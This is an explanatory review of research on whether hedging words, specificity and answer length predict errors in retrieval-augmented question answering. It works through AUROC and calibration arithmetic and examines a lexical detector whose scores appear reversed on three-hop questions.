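# Whether hedging words and answer length predict errors in retrieval-augmented question answering

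## How wording can be scored against errors in retrieval-based answers

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a language model receives passages fetched from a document collection or the web before it answers a question. AI search engines and many company help desks work this way. The passages supply facts missing from the model's training and give the reader something to check, but the answers can still be wrong. Researchers have studied whether lexical signals, which are features of an answer's text alone, such as its hedges, specificity or length, separate wrong answers from right ones. Their results depend a good deal on what they count as an error and how they score the signals.

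### From question to answer

*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) uses the example question "Who sings Does He Love Me with Reba?" (The song is called "Does He Love You".) A retriever, a separate search program, compares the question with a large store of passages and returns the closest matches. One match here is an entry on the song itself, which names Reba McEntire and Linda Davis as the singers. Two others concern *Reba: Duets*, a different album with different partners. The system puts the question and the passages into a prompt, and the language model writes an answer one word at a time, based on the question, the passages and the words so far.

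The researchers normally gave the models five passages at once. To show what each passage contributes, they also gave Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, one passage at a time. With the entry on the song, it correctly answered "Linda Davis". With one of the album passages it answered "Trisha Yearwood", and with the other it named Ronnie Dunn of Brooks & Dunn. None of the three answers contains a hedge, so a reader couldn't tell from the wording which one is right.

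Errors can arise in three ways. The passages may lack the fact, as both album passages do. They may contain it, but the model may misread them, for instance by copying the wrong figure from a table. Or the model may answer from model memory, meaning what it can state from training without the passages, and that memory may be false or out of date. These causes overlap, since a model often falls back on its memory when the passages lack the fact.

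The share of errors due to each cause varies widely between tests. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) attributes 149 failures, 74.5% of those it examined, to a retriever that found no document with the needed evidence. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, got nearly the opposite result on questions about long PDF documents. Their strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.4% from the question alone, 74.9% with three retrieved pages, and 81.7% with the pages that human annotators had marked as holding the answer. Perfect retrieval therefore recovered about 7 of the 25 missing points. Most of the remaining errors occurred on pages that did hold the evidence. The benchmark's design contributes to this result, because the models read images of pages instead of plain text and a third of the questions concern single-page charts, where a retriever cannot miss the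 evidence.

Misreading is clearest on tables in financial reports. Nine models averaged 28.9% on these even when given the right pages. When Sourati and colleagues added a typed copy of the tables to the same pages, GPT-5.4's score rose from 27.7% to 68.5%.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests directly for answers from memory by planting questions that fall into gaps in the available knowledge. Commercial systems still answered between 0 and 98% of these questions, depending on the system. The paper attributes this spread more to each product's policy on when to decline than to the quality of the model that writes its answers.

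### Correct answers and supported answers

An answer is correct when it matches the truth, and supported when the retrieved passages back it. The two usually occur together, but an answer can be one without the other.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a correct answer that the retrieved passages don't support. The question asks which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages list actresses but not their sitcom roles, so a model that answers correctly has supplied the role itself. When the passages were insufficient, leading models of 2024 gave correct answers 35–62% of the time, partly from memory and partly by guessing correctly on yes/no questions.

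The opposite mismatch can occur when a source is wrong. If the retriever had returned a fan page crediting Trisha Yearwood with the duet, the answer "Trisha Yearwood" would have been supported but incorrect. Joren and colleagues' definition allows for this, because it counts passages as sufficient if they yield a plausible answer, whether true or false. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often false statements accompany relevant sources. When GPT-4o cited a relevant retrieved passage, 97.1% of its statements were factual, compared with 93.8% for Llama-3.1. Some of the false statements may be misreadings of sound sources, since a statement can cite a relevant passage without being supported by it.

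Knowing that a source supports an answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes citations that support a statement from those the model relied on to produce it. The model did not rely on up to 57% of the citations studied, which suggests that models often answer from prior belief and attach a matching source.

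Suppose an answer is "The sources don't confirm it, but I think it was Linda Davis," and Linda Davis is correct. The hedge counts as a successful warning if a study tests hedges against support, but as a false alarm if it tests them against correctness. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata mix the two labels when they train their own error predictor, rating each passage by the average of correctness (0 or 1) and support (0 to 1). A correct answer with no support then gets 0.5, the same as a fully supported wrong one. They use correctness alone for their final evaluation.

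### Hedges, specificity and length

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks doubt, such as "might", "I think" or "it appears". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) call hedges weakeners and contrast them with strengtheners ("I'm certain it's...") and with plain statements, which carry no marker. To count them, they read model outputs, wrote text-matching patterns for the phrases they found, and checked random samples of 100 by hand. It took six rounds for accuracy to pass 90%, and the final lists had 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners. Other models may favour other phrases, so the lists need revision when the models change. The patterns can also count phrases that express no doubt about the answer, since "the drug might cause drowsiness" can be an accurate report of a known side effect.

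Specificity is the number of names, dates and numbers in an answer relative to its length. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, combines the rate of hedging phrases with the density of named entities, such as people and places, into one lexical confidence score. The intuition is that a vague answer makes few definite claims. But greater specificity could also predict more errors, because every extra date is another thing to get wrong. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) also lists answers that are too specific or too general for the user's need as a failure in their own right.

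Length, a count of words or tokens, is the signal whose link to error depends most on the grading rule. In the medical study, a whole response scored 0 if any part contained a factual error. A longer answer then has more chances to fail, so length will tend to predict error even if each sentence is as reliable as in a short answer. Two-word answers like "Linda Davis" pose a different problem because they contain hardly any wording to measure.

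Refusals create a similar problem for scoring hedges. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined failures in which the prompt contained the right passage. The model had responded with hedging language in 20% of these failures at 1.5 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion. If a study grades such non-answers as wrong, some of its hedges predict error by definition. Excluding refusals gives a cleaner test of whether hedging in an actual answer predicts error.

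### Why anyone would rely on wording

Counting words in a finished answer takes almost no computation, which is part of its appeal. Sampling methods have to generate several answers and compare them. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) puts the computation for semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning, at 5–10 times that for a single answer. Retrieval adds more, because the model has to process a long prompt of retrieved passages for each sample.

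Token probabilities, the likelihoods a model assigns to its own words, would take less computation, but the main closed models do not provide them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn them from its reasoning endpoints, that Anthropic had never offered them, and that Google had switched them off for Gemini 3.x. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page marks requests for them as "Ignored". Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quote the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug and was told that it was intended.

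A reader sees only the answer's text and perhaps some citations. The citations do little to help the reader spot errors. Excluding the planted questions in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's came with retrieved text attached.

### How the scores work

The usual score for an error signal is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every wrong answer has a higher doubt score than every right one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means right answers tend to have the higher doubt scores.

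Every AUROC here measures how well doubt predicts error. Scoring confidence against correctness gives the same number, because both the score and the label are reversed. Scoring confidence against error reverses only the score, so those AUROCs are subtracted from 1, and a reported 0.60 becomes 0.40. Lathkar's figures need this conversion and some extra caution, because his label is whether a second system, which searches a graph of linked facts, did better on the same question, rather than whether the first system's answer was wrong.

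Eight invented answers show the arithmetic:

| Answer | Outcome | Doubt score | Contains a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.8 | yes |
| B | right | 0.7 | no |
| C | wrong | 0.6 | no |
| D | wrong | 0.5 | no |
| E | right | 0.4 | no |
| F | wrong | 0.3 | no |
| G | right | 0.2 | no |
| H | right | 0.1 | no |

Four wrong and four right answers make 16 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A outscores all four right answers, C and D outscore three each, and F outscores two. The wrong answer scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

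Calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If confidence is 1 minus the doubt score and the table is split at a doubt of 0.5, answers A to D have an average confidence of 0.35, and one of the four is right, a gap of 0.10. Answers E to H have an average confidence of 0.75, and three of the four are right, so there is no gap. The groups are equal in size, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.05.

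Halving every doubt score leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.75. But all eight answers now fall in the confident group, with an average confidence of 0.775 when only half are right, and the calibration error rises to 0.275. Hayes and colleagues show the same thing with real data, using 1,953 answers given without retrieval and 15 confidence groups instead of two. When they rescaled the models' stated confidence with a standard statistical correction, calibration error fell from 0.299 to 0.034, while AUROC stayed at 0.610. Response length had an even lower calibration error, 0.028, but an AUROC of only 0.566. A signal can therefore have a low calibration error and still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error has no meaning for raw hedge counts or word counts until someone converts them into probabilities.

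Many lexical signals are simply present or absent, and for these AUROC reduces to a short formula:

AUROC = (1 + share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged) / 2

The formula comes from counting pairs of one wrong and one right answer. If *w* is the share of wrong answers flagged and *r* is the share of right answers flagged, then only the wrong answer is flagged in *w*(1 − *r*) of pairs, which count in full. Both or neither are flagged in *wr* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*) of pairs, which are ties and count half. The sum simplifies to (1 + *w* − *r*)/2.

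In the table, the hedge appears in one of the four wrong answers and in no right ones, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.25 − 0)/2 = 0.625. The score is low because the other three wrong answers have no hedge, which makes them indistinguishable from the right ones by this signal. A yes/no signal that flags a share *w* of wrong answers cannot score above (1 + *w*)/2. If hedges appear in 5% of wrong answers, the maximum is 0.525, even if no right answer contains one.

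Real hedges can be about that rare. Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, without retrieval. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers carried any marker of doubt or certainty. If half the answers were wrong and every marker was a hedge on a wrong answer, the hedges would flag 10% of the wrong answers, for an AUROC of 0.55. Prompts that asked for reasoning or a certainty level raised the share of answers with hedges to 14%, and 68% of those hedged answers were wrong. The researchers' other averages imply that about 55% of all answers were wrong, so the hedges flagged roughly 17% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The formula then gives an AUROC of about 0.54.

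## A word-and-length detector tested on 1,800 retrieval questions

Hedges alone flag too few wrong answers to score far above chance, but they can be combined with other features of the text. Lathkar's *Anchored Confabulation*, published in April 2026, tested such a detector on 1,800 questions answered with retrieval. The aim was to decide, with little computation, when a system should discard its first answer and try a different search method. Across all the questions, the detector did no better than chance. On questions that chain three facts together, its scores seemed to be reversed, with the most confident wording in the answers that most needed a second try. That reversal is the paper's main finding, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

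### How the detector scores an answer

The detector scores five features of an answer and adds them up, using weights that Lathkar set by hand.

| Feature | Weight | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 0.30 | phrases such as "I believe" or "approximately" |
| Specificity | 0.25 | few names and numbers for the answer's length |
| Phrases of struggle | 0.20 | "I cannot determine", "it's unclear", "based on the context" |
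| Question entities mentioned | 0.15 | leaving out people, places or things that the question names |
| Unusual length | 0.10 | being much shorter or longer than the dataset's average answer |

The total is a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the doubt score is 1 minus that. An answer with confidence below 0.65 counts as doubtful.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multi-hop questions, includes the question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" He died in Belfast, so the right answer is the pound sterling. To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a system answers, "Based on the context, Billy Giles died in Belfast, where the currency is the pound sterling." Assume also that each feature runs from 0 to 1, and that the two phrase features are 0 if a listed phrase appears and 1 otherwise.

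The answer has no hedge, so that feature scores 1. Three of its sixteen words belong to names, which gives a specificity of 0.19. It contains "Based on the context", which is on the list of struggle phrases, so that feature scores 0. It mentions Billy Giles, the only entity in the question, and its length is ordinary, so the last two features score 1 each.

Confidence = 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.19 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.60

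The detector flags this correct answer because its score is below the threshold. A wrong answer, "Billy Giles died in Dublin, where the currency is the euro," contains none of the listed phrases and scores 0.82.

### The questions, the two systems and the label

Lathkar drew the questions from four public datasets. Natural Questions supplied 500 that need a single fact, and HotpotQA supplied 500 that need two. Most of the HotpotQA questions link one fact to the next, and 94 ask for a comparison, such as which of two people is older. 2WikiMultiHopQA supplied 300 questions of the same two kinds. The last 500 came from MuSiQue and need two, three or four facts.

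MuSiQue is the hardest of the four by design. Trivedi and colleagues built its questions by chaining single-fact questions together, and kept a chain only if trained models could not answer a later link without the answer to the earlier one. Errors add up along a chain, so a model that independently gets each link right 80% of the time can get at most 51% of three-link questions right.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question twice, once with each of two retrieval systems. The plain system gave it the five passages closest to the question. The graph system also used a network of about 15,000 facts per dataset, which a smaller model had extracted from the passages. The system followed links in this network up to two steps from the entities in the question.

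Lathkar scored both answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The label is 1 if the graph system's answer scored higher and 0 otherwise, whether or not the plain system's answer was wrong. The detector used only the plain system's answer. A good detector in this test gives high doubt scores to the answers that the graph system improved on, which made up 57.7% of answers on average.

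### The overall result

Averaged over the four datasets, the AUROC was 0.478. The rank correlation between doubt and the label was −0.036, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both figures are about what random scores would produce.

The threshold of 0.65 did no better. The detector flagged 72% of answers, and the graph system improved on 56% of those. It improved on 57.7% of all answers, so picking answers at random would have worked as well. The detector flagged about 70% of the answers that the graph system improved on and about 75% of the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.475 under the formula for yes/no signals. When Lathkar estimated the results at other thresholds, the best was 0.90, which sends 98.9% of questions to the graph system and so makes the detector nearly pointless. The calibration error was again fairly low, at 0.107, even though the score could not separate the answers that the graph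 system improved on from the rest.

The detector's results also depend on the model's writing style. Lathkar ran the plain system again with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that hedges less. The detector flagged 30% of Haiku's answers, against 72% of Sonnet's. Its results for the two models matched on 46% of questions, and at those flagging rates about 41% would match by chance.

Other tests did use wrong answers as the label, and their results were also at chance, but they didn't involve retrieval. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on the physics and operation of MRI scanners, tested whether hedging predicted errors in 5,460 free-text responses from four models and found an AUROC of about 0.50 for each. Lathkar's check on medical exam questions, which used a simpler score built from hedges and named entities, gave 0.482 and 0.508.

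### Results by type of question

Lathkar argues that the average is near 0.5 because the signal works in opposite directions on different questions, not because it never works. The figures below are 1 minus his, so his 0.702 for three-hop questions becomes 0.298.

| Questions | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, one hop | 500 | 0.474 |
| HotpotQA, two linked facts | 406 | 0.552 |
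| HotpotQA, comparisons | 94 | 0.314 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, linked facts | 255 | 0.545 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, comparisons | 45 | 0.511 |
| MuSiQue, two hops | 264 | 0.472 |
| MuSiQue, three hops | 160 | 0.298 |
| MuSiQue, four hops | 76 | 0.366 |

Five of the eight groups are close to chance. The other three are reversed, the three-hop group most strongly. The four-hop result is weaker evidence because it comes from 76 questions and barely reaches statistical significance.

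The reversal also appears when the answers are sorted by confidence and split into fifths. This table shows the share of questions in each fifth on which the graph system did better, using all 500 questions from each dataset.

| Confidence of the plain answer | MuSiQue | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| Second | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Third | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 60.0% |
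| Highest fifth | 71.0% | 62.0% |

On MuSiQue the share rises by 23 percentage points from the least to the most confident answers. On Natural Questions it barely moves.

Lathkar attributes this to the model filling gaps from memory. On a three-hop question, the passages often cover the first and last links but not the middle one. A strong model has enough information about the people and places involved to supply a plausible middle link, and it states the result plainly and specifically. With two hops, he argues, the passages often contain the whole chain, and when they don't, the model hedges. With four hops, the gap is too large to fill as convincingly. Consistent with this, 48% of the plain system's wrong answers on three-hop questions had a confidence above 0.6, compared with 33% on two-hop and 30% on four-hop questions. These shares would be more informative alongside the same figures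 for right answers, which could be just as high.

In two examples, the detector scored a wrong answer stated without hedging above a hedged correct one. Asked when a university was founded, the model wrote "The university was founded in 1876." The detector gave this a confidence of 0.91, but the correct year was 1904. Asked for a country's capital, the model said it believed the answer might be Paris but wasn't certain. The detector gave this answer 0.48, although Paris was correct.

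The result on HotpotQA's comparison questions seems to be reversed for a different reason. Lathkar traces it mainly to one feature, whether the answer mentions the entities in the question. The simpler score of hedges and named entities had an AUROC of about 0.57 to 0.58 on the same questions, slightly better than chance, so the reversal has little to do with hedging.

He also reports that the three-hop reversal grows with the strength of the model. The AUROC was 0.418 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.298 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.269 for Opus 4.6. Two older models from other companies, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.473 and 0.562, but on only 77 and 32 questions, and neither differs significantly from chance. The three Claude models shared one set of labels. Labels based on one model's answers can't show whether another model's answers were wrong, so the trend may reflect the difficulty of the questions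 more than errors in the answers.

### How much the average hides

An average score can hide opposite effects. A detector that scores 0.70 on one set of questions and 0.30 on another set of the same size averages 0.50. HotpotQA is a mild example, with an overall score of 0.514 that combines 0.552 on linked facts with 0.314 on comparisons.

In Lathkar's data, though, no group scores above 0.552, so there is little positive signal for the three reversed groups to cancel. The other five average 0.509, weighted by size. Separating the questions by type therefore doesn't uncover a group in which hedges and vague wording give a useful warning of errors. At best, it uncovers a group in which they suggest that the answer is correct, and a program could use that only if it knew beforehand how many facts a question chains together.

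### What the trained classifier added

Lathkar then trained classifiers to predict the label from eleven inputs. Nine are properties of the question and the passages, such as the number of hops and the average passage length. Another is the lexical confidence score, and the last combines the agreement among repeated answers with the model's rating of the passages. Every prediction came from a classifier that was not trained on that question.

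| Inputs | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Nine question and passage features | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| Two answer scores | 0.524 | 0.678 |
| All eleven | 0.541 | 0.693 |

Logistic regression fixes the direction of each input's effect, so higher confidence either always raises the prediction or always lowers it. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, which can count high confidence against an answer on three-hop questions and ignore it elsewhere. With the same eleven inputs, gradient boosting scored 0.693 and logistic regression scored 0.541. The lexical score had the most influence of any input in the trees, at 28% of the total.

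Lathkar takes this as support for his account that the meaning of confidence changes with the number of hops. The middle row of the table fits that account less well, because the trees reached 0.678 from the two answer scores alone, without the question type as an input, and the nine other features added only 0.015. Most of the gain must come from an interaction between the two answer scores, or from one of them mattering only over part of its range, so what the trees learned may have little to do with hops.

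The classifier's scores also varied by group. It scored 0.759 on HotpotQA's linked questions, which Lathkar attributes to features of the question rather than the wording of the answer. On three-hop questions it scored 0.669, below the 0.702 from reversing the lexical score. On Natural Questions it scored 0.513.

In a working system, the classifier lowers running costs by sending fewer questions to the graph system. When it chose which 72% of questions to send, the average F1 was 0.426, compared with 0.385 when the lexical score chose the same number. Sending every question gave 0.472.

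### A second sample and conflicting figures

Lathkar repeated the three-hop test on 200 new questions from MuSiQue's training set. Confidence predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.531 (0.469 for doubt), which is not significantly different from chance. He calls this a weak positive replication because the direction is the same, but the effect shrank too much for ordinary sampling noise to explain. By a standard approximation, the gap between the two samples is nearly three times its standard error, and the new result for doubt is compatible with values from about 0.39 to 0.55, all well above the original 0.298.

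He attributes this to shorter reference answers in the new sample, which average 1.3 words or word pieces instead of 4.2. A full-sentence answer shares few words with such a short reference, so both systems score near zero and the label becomes noisy. The plain system's average F1 on the new questions was only 0.019. But short references are normal for MuSiQue. The six worked examples that Trivedi and colleagues print all have answers of one or two words.

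The retrieval index may be a bigger problem. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on multi-hop retrieval, reports that each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs. The original 500 questions would come with up to 10,000 paragraphs, or fewer without duplicates, which is consistent with the 6,958 documents in Lathkar's index. He used the same index for the new questions, which would have needed up to 4,000 paragraphs of their own. If those paragraphs were never added, the plain system was searching an index that lacked most of the answers. The new sample would then be a poor test of the original finding, and the reversal would still depend on 160 questions from a single sample.

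The paper also gives different figures for the same groups of questions. It reports an AUROC for Natural Questions of 0.474 in most places and 0.577 in another. The graph system did better on 62.5% of the original three-hop questions according to one table, and on 44% in another.

The differences are largest on MuSiQue, where Lathkar later ran an experiment that added correct facts to the prompt. Before he added any, the setup was supposed to match the main test, and he scored those answers with the simpler measure of hedges and named entities. The AUROC was 0.318 on two-hop questions, 0.387 on three-hop questions and 0.328 on four-hop questions. The two-hop questions, which looked like chance in the main test, are now the most reversed, and the three-hop questions are the least. The choice of detector can't explain all of the difference, because rescoring the three-hop answers with the full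 five features gave 0.384, still much closer to chance than the main test's 0.298. Each of these runs shows some reversal on MuSiQue, but the simpler measure doesn't support the claim that it peaks at three hops.

### What the label counts as a failure

The label compares two F1 scores, and F1 penalises extra words, so the label can be 1 when both answers are right but the graph system's is shorter. It can also be 0 when both answers are wrong and share no words with the reference, because the scores then tie at zero.

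Such cases may be common on MuSiQue. Lathkar describes the answers labelled 0 as correct, but the plain system's average F1 on that dataset was 0.083, and about 40% of its answers carry that label. Even if every other answer scored zero, these would average at most 0.21. Either many of them are wrong, or they are right but given in long sentences, which lowers F1. A detector would lose points for giving the wrong ones high doubt scores.

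The scores of other models suggest that F1 depends on style as well as accuracy. With the plain system, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.292 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.195. A small model from 2024 seems unlikely to have been more accurate than Sonnet with the same search index. Sonnet probably scored lower because it wrote longer answers. On Natural Questions, none of Sonnet's 500 answers matched the reference exactly.

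The label also depends on which two systems are compared. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) compared plain retrieval with six graph-based and summary-based variants under matched settings, with Llama-3.1-8B writing the answers. On Natural Questions, plain retrieval had the highest F1, 0.648, and the best of the others reached 0.630. In Lathkar's test, the graph system scored higher, at 0.242 compared with 0.070 for the plain system. The same wording in the plain system's answer could therefore be labeled a missed warning in one study and justified confidence in the other.

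### Citing a source counted as doubt

The invented answer about Billy Giles fell below the threshold because it contained the phrase "Based on the context". Without that phrase, its score rises from 0.60 to 0.81. Lathkar lists the phrase, along with "I cannot determine", as a sign that the model is struggling. In retrieval-augmented question answering, it usually just indicates where the answer came from. It also echoes the prompt's instruction to "Answer the question based on the provided passages."

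Other researchers count different phrases as hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompts a language model to pick out the hedges in a sentence, excluding phrases about sources such as "historical documentation confirms". The stated reason is that these phrases are too tied to their context to express uncertainty in other sentences.

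This choice could produce a reversal without any overconfident guessing. If the model cites the passages more often when they contain the answer, the detector gives higher doubt scores to well-supported answers. The graph system has less to improve on in those cases, so high doubt goes with a label of 0, and the AUROC drops below 0.5. Lathkar compared answers with and without passages and concluded that the model used more citation phrases when the passages directly answered the question, which is consistent with this explanation.

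The phrase list probably doesn't fully explain the reversal. The detector used the same list on one-hop questions, where it was near chance and not clearly reversed. The simpler score, which has no separate feature for struggle, still gave 0.387 on three-hop questions, although its list of hedges might include some of the same phrases. Rescoring the saved answers with the citation phrases removed would show how much of the reversal they cause, without generating new answers.

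## Counting hedges in answers and in reasoning text

Lathkar's detector counted "Based on the context" as a hedge because a fixed phrase list doesn't account for what a phrase means in its sentence. Human coders can consider the meaning, so they give a fairer test of hedging. In the main study of this kind, wrong answers contained hedges more often than right ones, but most wrong answers contained none. Words expressing doubt predict errors better in the working text that some models write before answering than in the answers themselves. All of this evidence comes from models answering without retrieval.

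### Hedges that models write unprompted

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question came in two forms. For example, one asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the other asked only, "Of which tribe was this chief?" Both forms had the same answer key, so a model that answered the second often had to guess who the question was about. The prompt called for accurate and concise answers and didn't mention uncertainty.

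Two of the researchers divided up the answers and coded the wording of each as hedged, assertive or in between. Hedged wording included phrases such as "I think" and "might", and assertive wording included words such as "definitely". The middle level included plain statements and mild qualifiers such as "likely" and "generally".

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. The table leaves out refusals and requests for clarification, and its AUROCs come from the formula for yes/no signals.

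| Questions | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22.3% | 8.2% | 0.57 |
| Subject removed | 27.3% | 16.4% | 0.55 |
| All | 24.7% | 11.1% | 0.57 |

Sadi and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.56, while the formula gives (1 + 0.247 − 0.111)/2 = 0.568. Their figure is slightly lower because they used all three levels and counted assertive answers as the least doubtful. The gap implies that assertive wording was a little more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

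Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. But only about 200 of the roughly 1,170 attempted answers had a hedge, so discarding every hedged answer would lower the error rate from 44% to 40%.

Hedges were also a weak sign that a model was guessing. Removing the subject from the question raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. Hedges became twice as common in right answers, but the increase in wrong answers was small enough to be due to chance. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of these questions. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers named the assumed subject or mentioned that something was missing.

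The two coders agreed less on hedging than on correctness. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.853 for correctness but initially 0.498 for wording. They reread the definitions, scored the wording again and reached 1.0. They had settled on one rule, but other coders might settle on a different one, such as counting "likely" as a hedge.

Counting refusals as errors could have changed the result much more. The coders had marked many requests for clarification, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", as wrong answers. After an audit, the researchers reclassified 247 replies as abstentions and excluded them from the error rates. If all 247 had counted as hedged wrong answers, the formula would have given an AUROC of about 0.69.

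The 2023 models that Zhou and colleagues tested also rarely hedged. Even when prompts asked for reasoning or a certainty level, six of the nine models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers with certainty markers were right only 53% of the time, but hedged answers were right even less often. The researchers attribute the rarity of hedges partly to training on human preferences, because the people who compared responses for that training were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

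### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

A hedge would be more useful if a model always used it for the same degree of doubt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests whether 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five sizes of Qwen3, do this on 11 datasets. The system prompt told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, so the hedges were not spontaneous.

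To measure what "probably" means for a model, the researchers took each sentence in which the model used the word and sampled more answers to the same question. If 2 of 10 new answers contradicted the sentence, the model's confidence in it was 0.8. They averaged these scores over all such sentences in a dataset to get the confidence value of "probably" for that dataset. This value measures agreement between samples, so a model that makes the same mistake every time still scores 1.

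Marker values were fairly stable within a dataset. Values estimated from one part of a dataset differed from the model's confidence in another part by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. Between datasets, the error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a marker's value varied between datasets by about a third of its average. If "probably" averaged 0.70, its value on any one dataset would typically differ from that average by about 0.23.

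For most models, a marker's value also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. A help desk that handles one kind of question could estimate the values from its own past answers, but it would have to estimate them again if the questions changed.

Different markers also had similar values within a dataset, typically varying by only 8% to 29% of their average, so "perhaps" and "probably" could indicate nearly the same confidence. Their order from least to most confident looked more consistent, with a correlation between datasets of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it didn't fall for Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether a sentence has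 a hedge is probably more informative than which hedge it has.

### Doubt words in reasoning text

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. A program can search these steps for doubt words in the same way it searches answers, though some companies release only a summary of them.

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, counted hedges in the reasoning chains of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models solved about 70% of the mathematics problems in Omni-MATH but only about 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects at expert level. The share of sentences with a hedge was only weakly related to accuracy. Correlations ranged from −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH to −0.04 for Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, which is not significantly different from zero. However,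 the list of hedges was broad and included "likely", "should" and "often".

A few specific words predicted errors better. When DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on Omni-MATH contained "guess", its answers were right about 30% of the time instead of the usual 72.5%. One rule marked an answer wrong if its reasoning contained any of the five words most strongly linked to errors. The rule's predictions had a correlation with the actual outcomes of 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.065 and 0.085 for a cutoff on the models' stated confidence.

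These results may partly reflect the topic of the question. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose the words from the same two benchmarks they tested them on, and their longer list of 25 includes "positions", "combination" and "four", which have little to do with doubt. DeepSeek-R1 solved 78% of the algebra problems in Omni-MATH but only 58% of those in discrete mathematics, where positions and combinations are common subjects. The researchers note that doubt words could simply be more common around harder problems.

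Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, avoided this problem by comparing right and wrong responses to the same question, which kept question difficulty the same for both groups. They sampled 100 responses per question from each reasoning model on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. In the two models whose wording they analysed, wrong responses had more hedges, such as "perhaps" and "might", for their length. They also had more words such as "wait" and "however".

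The same researchers trained a classifier to predict from such words whether a response was right, with F1 scores of 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for the other. (F1 here combines the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, unlike the word-overlap F1 in Lathkar's test.) These scores mean little without the share of responses that were right, because a classifier that called every response right would also score 0.75 if 60% of them were, and 0.86 if 75% were.

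Doubt in the reasoning may matter less if the model goes on to check its work. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, therefore counted checking phrases such as "let me check" as well as hedges:

Doubt score = number of hedges / (number of checking phrases + 1)

Reasoning with three hedges scores 3 if it contains no checks and 1 if it contains two. The average AUROC was 0.75 across seven reasoning models and three multiple-choice benchmarks.

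Of the 5,455 answers, 25.4% had no hedges in their reasoning, and 96.1% of those were correct. The researchers put the true accuracy at 99.4% after finding grading mistakes and ambiguous questions, but they rechecked only answers graded as wrong, so the recheck could only raise the figure.

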